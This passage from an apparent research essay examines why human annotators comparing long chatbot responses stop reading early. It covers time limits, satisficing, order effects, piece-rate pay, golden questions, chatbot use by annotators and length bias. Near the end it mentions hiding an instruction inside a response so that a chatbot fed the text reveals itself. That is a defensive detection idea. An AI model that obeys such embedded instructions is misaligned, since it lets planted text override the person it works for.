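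Some employers monitor activity as well as time. In *digital boss*, a blog series about AI training work, Salomons (2026) describes timers that passed a task to someone else if he went over the limit, and software that treated mouse movement as a sign of productivity. Workers whose score fell below 65% risked losing access to tasks. Salomons began moving the mouse slowly while he read, and eventually stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos.

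This is one person's account of an unnamed company, and most of his tasks involved images. But if such rules are common, they drive away people who want to sit and read, and leave long responses to workers who mind the rules less. Mouse records would also be a poor measure of reading, since workers would move the mouse just to look busy.

### Do tighter limits make judgements worse?

A time limit cuts reading short only if it is less than the time the annotator would otherwise take. A three-minute limit would make little difference to someone who usually finishes in 47 seconds, but it would stop her from reading two 500-word responses in full. Any test of time limits therefore has to account for text length.

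In the best-known experiment on time limits, *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena and colleagues (2016) had online workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. Limiting the time improved the judgements, which were best when workers had about 25 to 30 seconds per document. An average reader gets through only 100 to 120 words in that time, so workers could judge longer documents well without reading them in full.

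Relevance is usually easier than quality to judge from part of a text. A title or first paragraph often makes the subject clear, and an error near the end doesn't make a document irrelevant. The workers also judged one document at a time, so they didn't have to remember one text while reading another. The result probably applies to comparisons where one response misunderstands the question from the start. It is much weaker evidence about the tenant's item, where the openings look fine and the important difference comes later.

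Some of the benefit may have come from keeping workers focused. If so, a time limit well above the full reading time could have the same effect without forcing anyone to skip text. For two 500-word responses, the limit would be well over five minutes, and longer if annotators have to check facts.

Comparing studies doesn't settle whether more time raises agreement. Annotators in *LFQA-E* took about seven minutes per comparison and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, while those in PreferRead reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. But the *LFQA-E* annotators also had relevant training and a reference answer, and they had to pass a test before starting. Any of these could have raised agreement even if they had worked faster.

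A tight time limit could make annotators read the whole response carelessly or stop reading early. High agreement would not rule out early stopping, since annotators who all miss the same error near the end still agree.

To tell these effects apart, researchers could randomly assign annotators different time limits for the same pairs of responses and plant errors near the beginning of some responses and near the end of others. Under tight limits, annotators should miss more errors in both places if they are mainly reading carelessly, but mostly near the end if they are mainly stopping early. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on long chatbot responses.

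## Why do annotators stop early, and does the opening then decide?

Even without a time limit, annotators have a reason to stop early, because once one response looks better, reading the rest takes time and usually doesn't change their choice. Annotators who stop early choose based on the opening alone, but for those who read on, later information can change the choice, and in some experiments it counts for more than early information. Some researchers explain unreliable labels differently, arguing that annotators often have no settled preference to report, however much they read.

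### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) suggested that people facing complicated choices set an aspiration level, the least they would be satisfied with, and look for an option that reaches it. He doubted that they work out the value of every option and pick the best. In one of his examples, a house seller considers $15,000 acceptable. If she has to answer each offer before she sees the next, she can take the first one that reaches her price. This way of choosing became known as satisficing.

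Simon also pointed out that when gathering information takes effort, people have to decide how much to gather. They can save a lot of work by looking only for a satisfactory result. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ possible sequences, but found that a player looking for a clearly winning position needs to examine fewer than 100 of them.

Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, can be a sound strategy. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that this approach usually does worse than full calculation when people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can do very well when they don't. Annotators are closer to the second situation, since they can't list everything an unread page might contain.

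In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used Simon's idea to explain careless survey answers. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues (2009), he assumed that people have limited mental resources and try to save effort. Answering a question carefully means understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgement and reporting it. People who satisfice do some of these steps superficially or skip them. Krosnick expected this to happen more often when a question is difficult and when the person is less able or less motivated to answer it.

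Comparing two long responses is difficult in ways most survey questions are not. The annotator has to remember the first response while reading the second, match up points that come in a different order, and weigh one response's strengths against the other's different strengths. All of this gets harder as responses get longer.

Ability includes knowledge of the subject as well as reading skill. In the tenant's item, an annotator who knows small claims procedure can see at once which filing deadline is right. Someone who doesn't would have to look up the deadline, so she gains little just by reading that far.

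Motivation depends on whether the annotator finds the work interesting, believes it matters and expects someone to check it. The evidence that motivation affects satisficing is mixed. An early survey study, *Satisficing: A Strategy for Dealing with the Demands of Survey Questions*, found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, but not among those who cared little about the topic. Pay and checks may still matter, since they give people a reason to be careful about topics that don't interest them.

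### When is it worth reading on?

A simple stopping rule compares the benefit of finishing with its cost. The annotator gains by reading on if

V × Δp > c × t

V is how much more a correct label is worth to her than a wrong one, and Δp is how much finishing would raise her probability of being right. Finishing takes time t, and each unit of her time is worth c, so finishing uses time worth ct. Krosnick's conditions roughly match the terms in the formula: difficulty increases t, ability increases Δp, and motivation increases V.

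Suppose an annotator is 80% confident in her choice after reading the opening, and finishing would take three minutes and raise her confidence to 86%. If her time is worth $12 an hour, those minutes cost her $0.60. For a gain of six percentage points, finishing is worthwhile only if a correct label is worth more than $10 to her.

That is a lot for one item, since at $12 an hour she earns $0.92 for a full 4.6-minute reading of the prompt and two 500-word responses. Even if she lost the whole payment for every wrong label, she would do better to stop. The risk of losing future work could change that, and the section on payment covers how pay and checks set V.

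The rule also explains why reading to the end can feel like a waste of time. Over 100 such items, she might change her mind on ten after finishing the responses, correcting eight mistakes and making two new ones. That would raise her score from 80 to 86, but the other 90 choices would stay the same. If nobody tells her which labels were right, she never learns that eight of her changes were corrections.

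An annotator has even more reason to stop when she is more confident. If the opening leaves her 95% sure, reading the rest can improve her accuracy by at most five percentage points, so a correct label must be worth more than $12 to justify three more minutes.

Annotators don't do these calculations for each item. A satisficing annotator would follow a simpler rule, such as stopping when she feels fairly sure. Mathematicians have proved that stopping at a fixed threshold is the best policy for some simple search problems, but an annotator has to set her threshold by guessing how often the rest of a response matters.

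### How people skim when time is short

Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave students just over five minutes to learn from articles of more than 3,000 words. They expected readers to stay with a passage as long as it was informative enough, then jump to the next one. Eye tracking in their second experiment fitted this expectation. Readers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of a page. They also spent more time on earlier pages, though this is weaker evidence, because people who read half an article straight through showed the same pattern when time ran short.

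In the first experiment, skimmers remembered the main ideas better than people who spent the same time reading half the article at normal speed. They did no better on minor details or on conclusions that required combining facts. They were also more inclined to accept test statements as true, including false ones. If annotators skim in the same way, they will get a fair idea of what a response covers but may well miss an error in a detail, such as a wrong deadline.

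Wilkinson, Reader and Payne found another kind of satisficing among learners who divided limited time between several texts. Most often, they came to prefer some texts without explicitly comparing them. An annotator could likewise settle on the first response that seems good enough and only glance at the other.

### When the opening is enough

Stopping early does little harm when the opening predicts the rest. If the first sentence misinterprets the question, the rest of the response rarely corrects the mistake. Duggan and Payne also note that writers often learn to put important orienting material first, so the beginning is a reasonable guide to what follows.

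The opening can be a good guide even if it says nothing about the quality of the rest. Suppose both halves of a response matter equally, and the differences in quality between two responses follow a bell curve in each half. Let ρ be the correlation between the difference in the first half and the difference in the second. The probability that the response with the better first half is also better overall is

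P = 1/2 + arcsin(√((1 + ρ)/2)) / π

With no correlation between the halves, an annotator who reads only first halves would agree with a full reading 75% of the time, because the first half makes up half of the total. Agreement would rise to 83% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 90% with a correlation of 0.8.

A developer might even prefer quick labels if the mistakes were random. For many purposes, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy of each label. By that measure, about 1.44 quick labels with 80% accuracy are worth as much as one careful label with 86%. In the example above, a full reading takes 4.6 minutes and reading only the opening takes 1.6, so a developer could collect almost three quick labels in the time one careful label takes.

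However, early stopping causes systematic mistakes on pairs where the opening favors one response and the later text favors the other. Annotators who stop early could be right on 80% of all items and still be wrong on almost every item like the tenant's, and collecting more labels from them would not help.

### What "primacy" can mean

Researchers and developers may use "primacy" for any case where the opening of a text seems to decide the judgement, but this can happen for different reasons. The annotator may not have read the rest. She may have read it but given it less weight, which is the primacy effect in the strict sense. Or the opening may contain more of the information that matters, so a careful reader would also rely on it. The table shows how two changes to the task would help distinguish these explanations.

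| Explanation | If she had to read everything | If the same flaw came early |
|---|---|---|
| She didn't read the tail | She might notice the flaw and change her choice | She would be much more likely to notice it |
| She read the tail but gave it less weight | Her choice would stay the same | The flaw would count for more |
| The opening contains more of what matters | Her choice would usually stay the same | The flaw would count about the same |

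More than one explanation can apply to the same choice. For example, an annotator may skim the end of a response because the opening already contains most of what she needs, then give too little weight to the few words she reads there.

A preference for whichever response comes first on the screen is a separate problem. Survey researchers also call this preference primacy. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, for instance, use the term for choosing the first answer on a list, which they treat as a sign of satisficing. A developer can balance out this bias by randomizing which response comes first, but that doesn't correct for neglected endings, because each response has the same opening and ending wherever it appears.

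### Does early or late information count for more?

Experiments on the order of information help show what happens when people do take in all of it. In the best known, reported in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (Asch, 1946), people listened to a list of traits and described the person. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described someone whose problems held back his abilities.

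Nobody could skip the end of the list, so skipping can't explain the difference. Asch believed that people formed an impression from the first traits and interpreted the later ones to fit it. "Impulsive", for example, seemed more positive after "intelligent" than after "envious". But when 24 other people heard both orders, ten said their impression stayed the same, and some of them explained that they had waited for the whole list before forming one.

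Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five later experiments with 2,882 people in total and found a small primacy effect. She also tested whether the effect occurs because listeners assume that speakers mention the most important things first. If so, it should disappear when people know that a computer has put the words in random order, but she found no evidence for this explanation. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of replications, classes her results as mixed. It also lists one failed replication of Asch's work, but that study tested the importance of the trait "warm", not word order.

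In other tasks, the latest information has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model explains how this can happen when people revise their opinion after each piece of evidence. In a simplified version, the opinion S runs from 0 to 1. A good point of strength g raises it by g × (1 − S), and a flaw of strength b lowers it by b × S. A flaw therefore lowers the opinion more when it is already high.

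Suppose an annotator's opinion of a response starts at 0.5, and she reads a good point and a flaw, each with a strength of 0.4. If the good point comes first, her opinion rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the flaw comes first, her opinion falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. She therefore ends with a lower opinion when the flaw comes last. Two good points would give the same result in either order.

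As predicted, experiments find that recency appears when evidence conflicts and grows with the size of the conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a larger recency effect when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) found recency among professional auditors, so experience in judging evidence does not necessarily prevent it.

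Averages may hide large differences between people. In an experiment on updating beliefs, Sarnoff found that order mattered for only a quarter to a third of participants. Those people overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed.

The way people form a judgement also affects whether the opening or the ending counts for more. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people give one judgement at the end of a short, simple series, because the first item acts as a starting point. They expected recency when people work through complex material step by step, and a shift back towards primacy in long series as attention fades. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite earlier work for a different rule, that judgements formed during reading tend towards primacy and judgements from memory tend towards recency. The two rules give different predictions for an annotator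 comparing two 500-word responses, who gives one verdict at the end but probably forms opinions as she reads.

The effect of a late flaw can therefore depend on whether the annotator reads far enough to notice it. If she stops before the wrong deadline in response A, it doesn't affect her judgment. If she notices it after forming a good opinion of A, it may count against A more than it would have in the first line. Evidence that unread endings don't affect people's judgments therefore doesn't show that people discount the endings they read.

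### Moving the same flaw

The planted errors proposed in the previous section would also show whether a flaw's position matters if the same error appeared early in one copy of a response and late in another. Nobody seems to have published such a test with chatbot responses, or a close equivalent with student essays or search results.

The nearest match is another of Asch's experiments. One group heard six mostly favorable traits, such as "intelligent", "skillful" and "practical", followed by "evasive". Another group heard the list in reverse. People more often formed a favorable impression when "evasive" came last, though the result was less clear than with his other list.

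Reactions to the late flaw varied widely. Some people treated "evasive" as a minor trait or left it out of their description. Others changed their whole view of the person, and one began to think of him as "sneaky or sly". A factual error at the end of a response could divide annotators in the same way, although an error such as a wrong deadline is harder to reinterpret than a trait because it is wrong regardless of what came before it.

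### Do annotators have a preference to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels would be unreliable even if annotators read every word. They start from research on political surveys, where people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that this happens because most people answer from whatever ideas come to mind at the time.

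Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of label. Some reflect genuine preferences, and some are "non-attitudes", which people give because the task requires an answer. Others reflect preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever stands out, and the rest come from measurement failures, such as confusion about the task.

They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where someone had given the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

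Incomplete reading can't explain that example, because the reply is only eight words long. But the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, since Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their inconsistent scores. In PRISM, people saw several models' replies to their first message side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored lower beside a better one.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Annotators can hardly stop early when a prompt is only a sentence or so long, though careless reading could still explain some of the differences.

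They also tested the effect of leaving out the less consistent annotators. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and compared this with the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. This is a crude measure of consistency, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious privacy violations would also look inconsistent.

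According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference in average harm rating between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

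The 18.6% figure also seems too high. In simulations with five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure probably adds the two counts together. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out less consistent annotators would produce better reward models.

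They also consider whether inattention could explain their results, but reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. The link with content is partly built into their method, because they used the type of content to decide which inconsistencies were non-attitudes. One of their examples of measurement failure looks like a reading problem. A chatbot had only repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored the response 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.

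### How to tell the two explanations apart

Consistency checks alone can't distinguish annotators who lack a preference from those who didn't read the whole response, because an annotator who stops at the same place each time may well repeat her choice. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes a similar problem with questionnaires, where quick, good-enough answers can make results look more reliable than they are. Keeping only the most consistent annotators could therefore favor people who stop early.

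Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest swapping the order of two responses to test for satisficing. This would catch an annotator who usually picks whichever response comes first, but not one who reads only the opening of each.

A better test would show annotators some items twice and record what they read each time. If they change their choices mainly when they read further the second time, incomplete reading is the more likely cause. If they read the same passages and still change their choices, their preferences are probably unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, though recording what people read would cost extra.

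Researchers could also show annotators a passage they had skipped and ask them to choose again. Some annotators would see a passage with a serious flaw, and others would see a harmless one. If incomplete reading caused the original choice, annotators should switch mainly after seeing the flaw, and nearly always away from the response that contains it. If they had no settled preference, they should switch about as often after a harmless passage as after a flawed one, and in both directions.

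The answer may depend on how the two responses differ. In the tenant's item, an annotator may have no stable view on whether sympathy should come before practical advice, and reading to the end won't give her one. But she almost certainly prefers a correct deadline to a wrong one, and she can act on that preference only if she reads far enough to find the error and knows enough to recognize it.

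## Does payment per item make annotators read less?

A piece rate, a fixed payment for each finished item, gives annotators a reason to read less, because reading less saves time and doesn't lower the payment. Nobody seems to have measured this effect by paying some preference annotators per item and others per hour and recording what they read. Experiments on other online work show that people can take more care when careful work earns more, but the usual checks on preference labels are poor at detecting when an annotator skipped the end of a response.

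### What skimming earns

De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten items averaging 356 words each. At 238 words per minute, reading all ten items takes 15 minutes, so the pay works out to $12 an hour, not counting time spent on the tutorial. Someone who read half of each item would finish in 7.5 minutes and earn $24 an hour.

The real gain from reading only half the text was probably smaller, because annotators also had to complete a tutorial with two examples and two practice items, and give a reason for each choice. If this extra work took five minutes in total, annotators would earn $9 an hour by reading everything and $14.40 by reading half. Each person could do only ten items, so finishing sooner would earn more money only for those who had other paid work to do.

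An annotator with a steady supply of items earns, per hour,

60w / (m + n/s)

where w is the payment per item, n is the number of words she reads, s is her reading speed in words per minute, and m is the number of minutes she spends on everything else. Suppose m is zero and w is $0.92, which gives $12 an hour for reading a 100-word prompt and two 500-word responses in full. If she stops after 1.6 minutes, as in the previous section's example, she earns $34.50 an hour.

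If the payment per item is fixed, annotators gain more from stopping early when the responses are longer. An annotator paid $0.92 to compare two 1,000-word responses earns $6.26 an hour by reading both in full, which takes 8.8 minutes, and $34.50 an hour by stopping after 1.6 minutes. De Langis and colleagues limited this problem by giving every annotator ten items with a similar total length.

A similar problem may arise in other annotation work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, online workers drew boxes around faces in photographs with up to 14 faces each. Accuracy dropped markedly as the number of faces rose. The paper suggests badly designed pay as one cause, along with differences in workers' experience and the mental load of crowded images.

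Fan and colleagues paid $2 per question, so an annotator would have to finish each question in ten minutes to earn $12 an hour. Reading an English question, its reference answer and four responses once takes about 5.4 minutes, which would leave 46 seconds for each of the six comparisons. In that time she could compare her impressions, but she could hardly check each response against the reference point by point, as the instructions required.

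### Hourly pay and quotas

An annotator paid by the hour earns nothing extra by finishing an item early, but she may still skim to save effort. A quota can also put her under the same pressure as a piece rate. If she must finish 20 of the 1,100-word items an hour, she has three minutes for each and has to skip about a third of the text. With a quota of ten, she has six minutes per item and can read everything.

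A time limit works much like payment per item. In 2025, a GlobalLogic rater described a limit of 15 minutes per item, which meant completing at least four an hour, however the company calculated her pay.

Some researchers set a fixed payment based on the expected time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, aimed for $12 an hour and raised the payment if the work took longer than estimated. This protects workers when the estimate is too low, but faster workers still earn more per hour.

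### Does better pay produce better work?

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports two experiments in which higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. In one, workers put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Better-paid workers did more of these tasks, but no more accurately. In the other, people looked for words in a jumble of letters. They did more puzzles when they were paid than when they were not, but the size of the payment affected neither the number of puzzles nor the quality of the work.

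A higher piece rate doesn't necessarily give annotators more reason to read carefully. If the payment per item doubles, an annotator loses twice as much in earnings by spending time finishing a response. Even if she loses the payment for every wrong label, the expected gain from reading further also doubles, so her best stopping point stays the same.

Bonuses for good work change that balance. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered them for four tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a base payment of $0.50 and a main bonus of $1.

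| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos in an article of 500 to 700 words | Yes, by 0.42 typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per extra minute | More correct answers |
| Copying out two handwritten passages | No clear relationship | No significant effect overall |
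| Transcribing ten short clips of accented speech | No clear relationship | No significant effect |

Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses help when extra effort improves the result. People already got 95% of the handwritten words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. In the audio task they got only 75% right, but listening longer didn't seem to help.

Of the four tasks, proofreading is the closest to reading responses. Workers earned the bonus if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Giving everyone an extra $1 regardless of quality raised the number of typos found by as much as the bonus did, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts, possibly because Ho and colleagues let each person do the task only once. Higher pay therefore gave workers more to lose if the researchers rejected their work, without making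 it more profitable to rush to the next item.

Fear of rejection did seem to make workers more careful. Workers who had no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when the researchers guaranteed payment for finding just one typo. Without that guarantee, they apparently assumed that poor work might go unpaid and lower their approval rating, the share of past work that employers have accepted. A piece rate can therefore encourage some care even if nobody tells workers that their work will be checked.

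In another comparison, some workers could earn the bonus by finding five typos, and others by finding 25% of the typos other workers found. Each article had 20 typos, so the two targets were about equally hard, but the first group found 1.9 fewer typos. The line numbers of the typos they found showed that they had not stopped reading earlier. They may have read less carefully throughout, or stopped reporting typos once they had enough. Preference annotators might still stop early, because they can feel sure of their choice after one paragraph, while proofreaders know that any line may contain an error.

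Other experiments have had conflicting results on how much pay matters. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues suspect that all the bonuses in an experiment by Yin's group were large enough to get people's best effort, since even the smallest was four times the basic payment. Ho's group found that a five-cent bonus on top of $0.50 had little effect. Robertson and Yoon found in *You Get What You Pay For* that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention.

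These results may not carry over to preference labels, which often have no objectively correct answer. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* gives a similar warning about social science, where researchers often can't verify answers the way they can check whether images are in the right order.

Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better work. For preference annotation, such a pilot would need a better measure of quality than agreement between annotators, which can't reveal an error that both missed.

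Paying annotators to match one another could encourage them to stop reading early. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. But if most preference annotators judge responses by their openings, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

### How much does a wrong label have to cost?

Checks can make reading to the end worthwhile if mistakes cost the annotator enough. Suppose a company checks a share q of the labels, and each wrong label it finds costs her an amount F. A correct label is then worth

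V = q × F

more to her than a wrong one. With a 5% chance of losing $20, V is $1.

That is far too little in the previous section's example, where three more minutes of reading raised accuracy by six percentage points and V had to be more than $10. If the company checks 5% of labels, a mistake it catches would have to cost her over $200, the pay for more than 200 items.

No company could realistically fine an annotator that much, but losing future work might cost her as much. If the job pays $2 an hour more than her next-best option and she works 20 hours a week, losing it would cost her $200 in five weeks. But in the example, even an annotator who reads everything is wrong 14% of the time, so the company can't dismiss people over one wrong label and has to judge them on many labels together.

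### Paying for correct answers to golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out how such a system should behave. They use a principal-agent model, an economic model of hiring someone whose effort the employer can't see. Golden questions are items with known answers that the company mixes in with ordinary ones.

The annotator chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, she judges an item carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. In another, θ multiplies the difference between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so she picks at random when θ is 0 and her choices follow the usual formula when θ is 1.

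The company announces a base wage and a bonus. It estimates θ from the annotator's answers to n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test. She weighs the bonus against the effort it takes to earn it, and the company has to anticipate this when it sets the wage, the bonus and the pass mark.

If her effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, adding golden questions would quickly make failure very unlikely. For example, a 10% failure rate with 25 golden questions would fall to about 0.5% with 100. But once she is almost certain to pass, she can save effort by moving closer to the pass mark, so the company has to leave a real chance of failure to keep her effort up. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 would reduce the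 10% failure rate only to about 4%.

A rough calculation shows where this formula comes from. The random error in the estimate of θ is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose her true effort is z standard errors above the pass mark. A little more effort raises her chance of the bonus in proportion to √n × φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For a given bonus, this gain has to match how much she dislikes the extra effort, which doesn't depend on n. So φ(z) must shrink like 1/√n, which makes z about √(log n). Her chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, which shrinks like 1/√(n log n).

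A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that pay that rises steadily with measured quality is a better contract than an all-or-nothing bonus. The company's loss from not seeing the annotator's effort then shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter, compared with to about two fifths under the all-or-nothing bonus. A small payment for each golden question she answers correctly would work this way. Without a pass mark, there is no score at which she can safely stop trying.

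The theory assumes that annotators know the rules and respond to them precisely, but real workers may not. An annotator who doesn't know the pass mark can't aim just above it, and the proofreaders reacted differently to two nearly equal targets.

The companion paper also proposes a self-consistency check, which measures how often an annotator agrees with herself instead of with an expert. This avoids penalizing people whose tastes differ from the expert's. If an annotator judges each item carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses, and her careful judgments of the same item always match, she will agree with herself with probability (1 + θ²)/2. That is 82% when θ is 0.8 and 50% when she always guesses.

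Both papers treat low effort as random error. That doesn't describe an annotator who always decides from the opening of each response, and she could pass a self-consistency check by repeating her mistakes.

### The golden-question experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They suggest using a reward model to shortlist the pairs on which it is most certain, then having human experts make the final selection. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched more than 90% of the labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

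They then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific to pick the safer of two responses in nine items, two of which were golden questions. The golden questions looked like ordinary items, except that half the annotators saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

With ordinary-looking golden questions, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven items right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions separated careful and careless annotators slightly better, but the two gaps differ by only about 0.3 of an item per person, which is weak evidence with 45 people in each group. The experiment had no group without golden questions, so it doesn't show that the questions made anyone more careful.

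The instructed questions could also fail careful annotators. In the published example about using social media to hurt a former partner, the instruction was to pick the response that explained how to do it. Someone who missed the instruction but correctly chose the safer response would have failed. If this happened often, the group that failed would have included some careful people, narrowing the gap.

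### Could a golden question reveal an unread ending?

Annotators could have passed both golden questions in this experiment after reading one sentence of each response. In one, a user asked how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. The first sentence of one response suggested a method, and the first sentence of the other rejected the idea. The other question, about social media, was just as clear from the first sentences. In the instructed version, the instruction was part of the prompt, so annotators could pass without reading the responses.

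Choosing golden questions for their clear answers makes this more likely, because when one response is obviously better, the difference often shows in the first few lines. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* chose its four test questions from items on which people had agreed strongly, which can also favor easy items. Fan and colleagues required 90% consistency on 35 sample records before annotators could start, but that doesn't show whether they kept reading carefully afterwards.

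Ordinary items are also inefficient for this purpose. An annotator would have to answer about 420 golden questions to distinguish 80% accuracy from 86% in the earlier example, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. If one item in 20 is golden, she would have to label 8,400 items, which would take more than 600 hours if she read everything in full.

Items whose ending reverses the impression given by the opening would work much better. Suppose careful readers get 80% of these items right and people who stop early get 20%. With seven items and a pass mark of four, about 3% of careful readers would fail and about 3% of people who stop early would pass.

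Annotators will soon recognize these questions if the two responses are identical until the last paragraph. The responses in the tenant's item open differently, but the decisive error near the end is a wrong deadline, and it would be unfair to fail someone who read it and didn't know the law. A better error would be one that any reader can spot, such as a final paragraph that contradicts the advice before it.

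### Letting a chatbot do the reading

An annotator can avoid reading altogether by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its choice. If this takes 30 seconds, an annotator paid $0.92 per item earns about $110 an hour.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), the newest large study, found that AI assistance was rare on Prolific. It surveyed 2,500 workers and compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records of 712,930 submissions. A few workers accounted for much of the AI use, and researchers routinely approved their work. Workers donated the histories, which covered only ChatGPT, so the study could have missed people who used other chatbots or didn't want to share their records. It also notes that fully automated agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

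Other measurements vary widely with the platform and the task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted survey answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though it had only 250 participants. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro) estimated that about a third of Prolific workers used AI to summarize scientific abstracts. That rate is probably higher than for most tasks, because summarizing is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

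In a second experiment, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro asked workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text. Together, these measures cut the estimated rate of AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Across the whole experiment, workers who admitted using AI finished in 21.9% less time. But only 11 of the 31 people whose work showed the clearest signs of AI use said they had used it.

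Preference annotators who used a chatbot would be harder to catch than workers who used one to write answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers how they had recognized AI-written answers from online workers. The most common signs were writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers. A choice between two responses has no writing style, and an annotator can wait before clicking. A chatbot would also get most golden questions right if the correct answers were clear.

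If annotators use a chatbot, their labels might even reflect the endings of responses more, since a chatbot processes both responses in full. But the developer would be paying human prices for AI labels and mistaking the chatbot's biases for human preferences.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding instructions aimed at AI. Recording keystrokes helps little when annotators answer with a single click. An instruction hidden in one of the responses could still work, because an annotator who pasted the text into a chatbot would paste the instruction too.

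## How does the length of a response distort the label?

When people compare two responses, they tend to choose the longer one. Part of this preference makes sense, because a longer response often contains more useful material. But in the closest thing to a controlled test, lawyers preferred the better of two legal answers 70% of the time, and only 44% of the time after researchers made the weaker answer the longer one. Developers can estimate the effect of length and subtract it, but they still learn nothing about text the annotator never read.

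### Why longer responses might win

A longer response may contain more of what the user asked for. If only one answer to the tenant includes a sample letter, annotators have a good reason to prefer that answer.

An annotator who sees a long answer beside a short one may also take the greater length as a sign of thoroughness before she has read much of either.

Training can then turn a small human tendency into a large one. This happens after annotators have chosen, so it can add to either of the other effects.

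| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Longer responses contain more useful material | Padding doesn't help, and length stops mattering when two responses have equally useful content |
| Length stands in for reading | Padding helps even if it only repeats earlier points, and helps most when annotators read little |
| Training amplifies the preference | Length affects the reward model's scores more than it affects annotators' choices, and responses grow during training |

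### Measuring the preference

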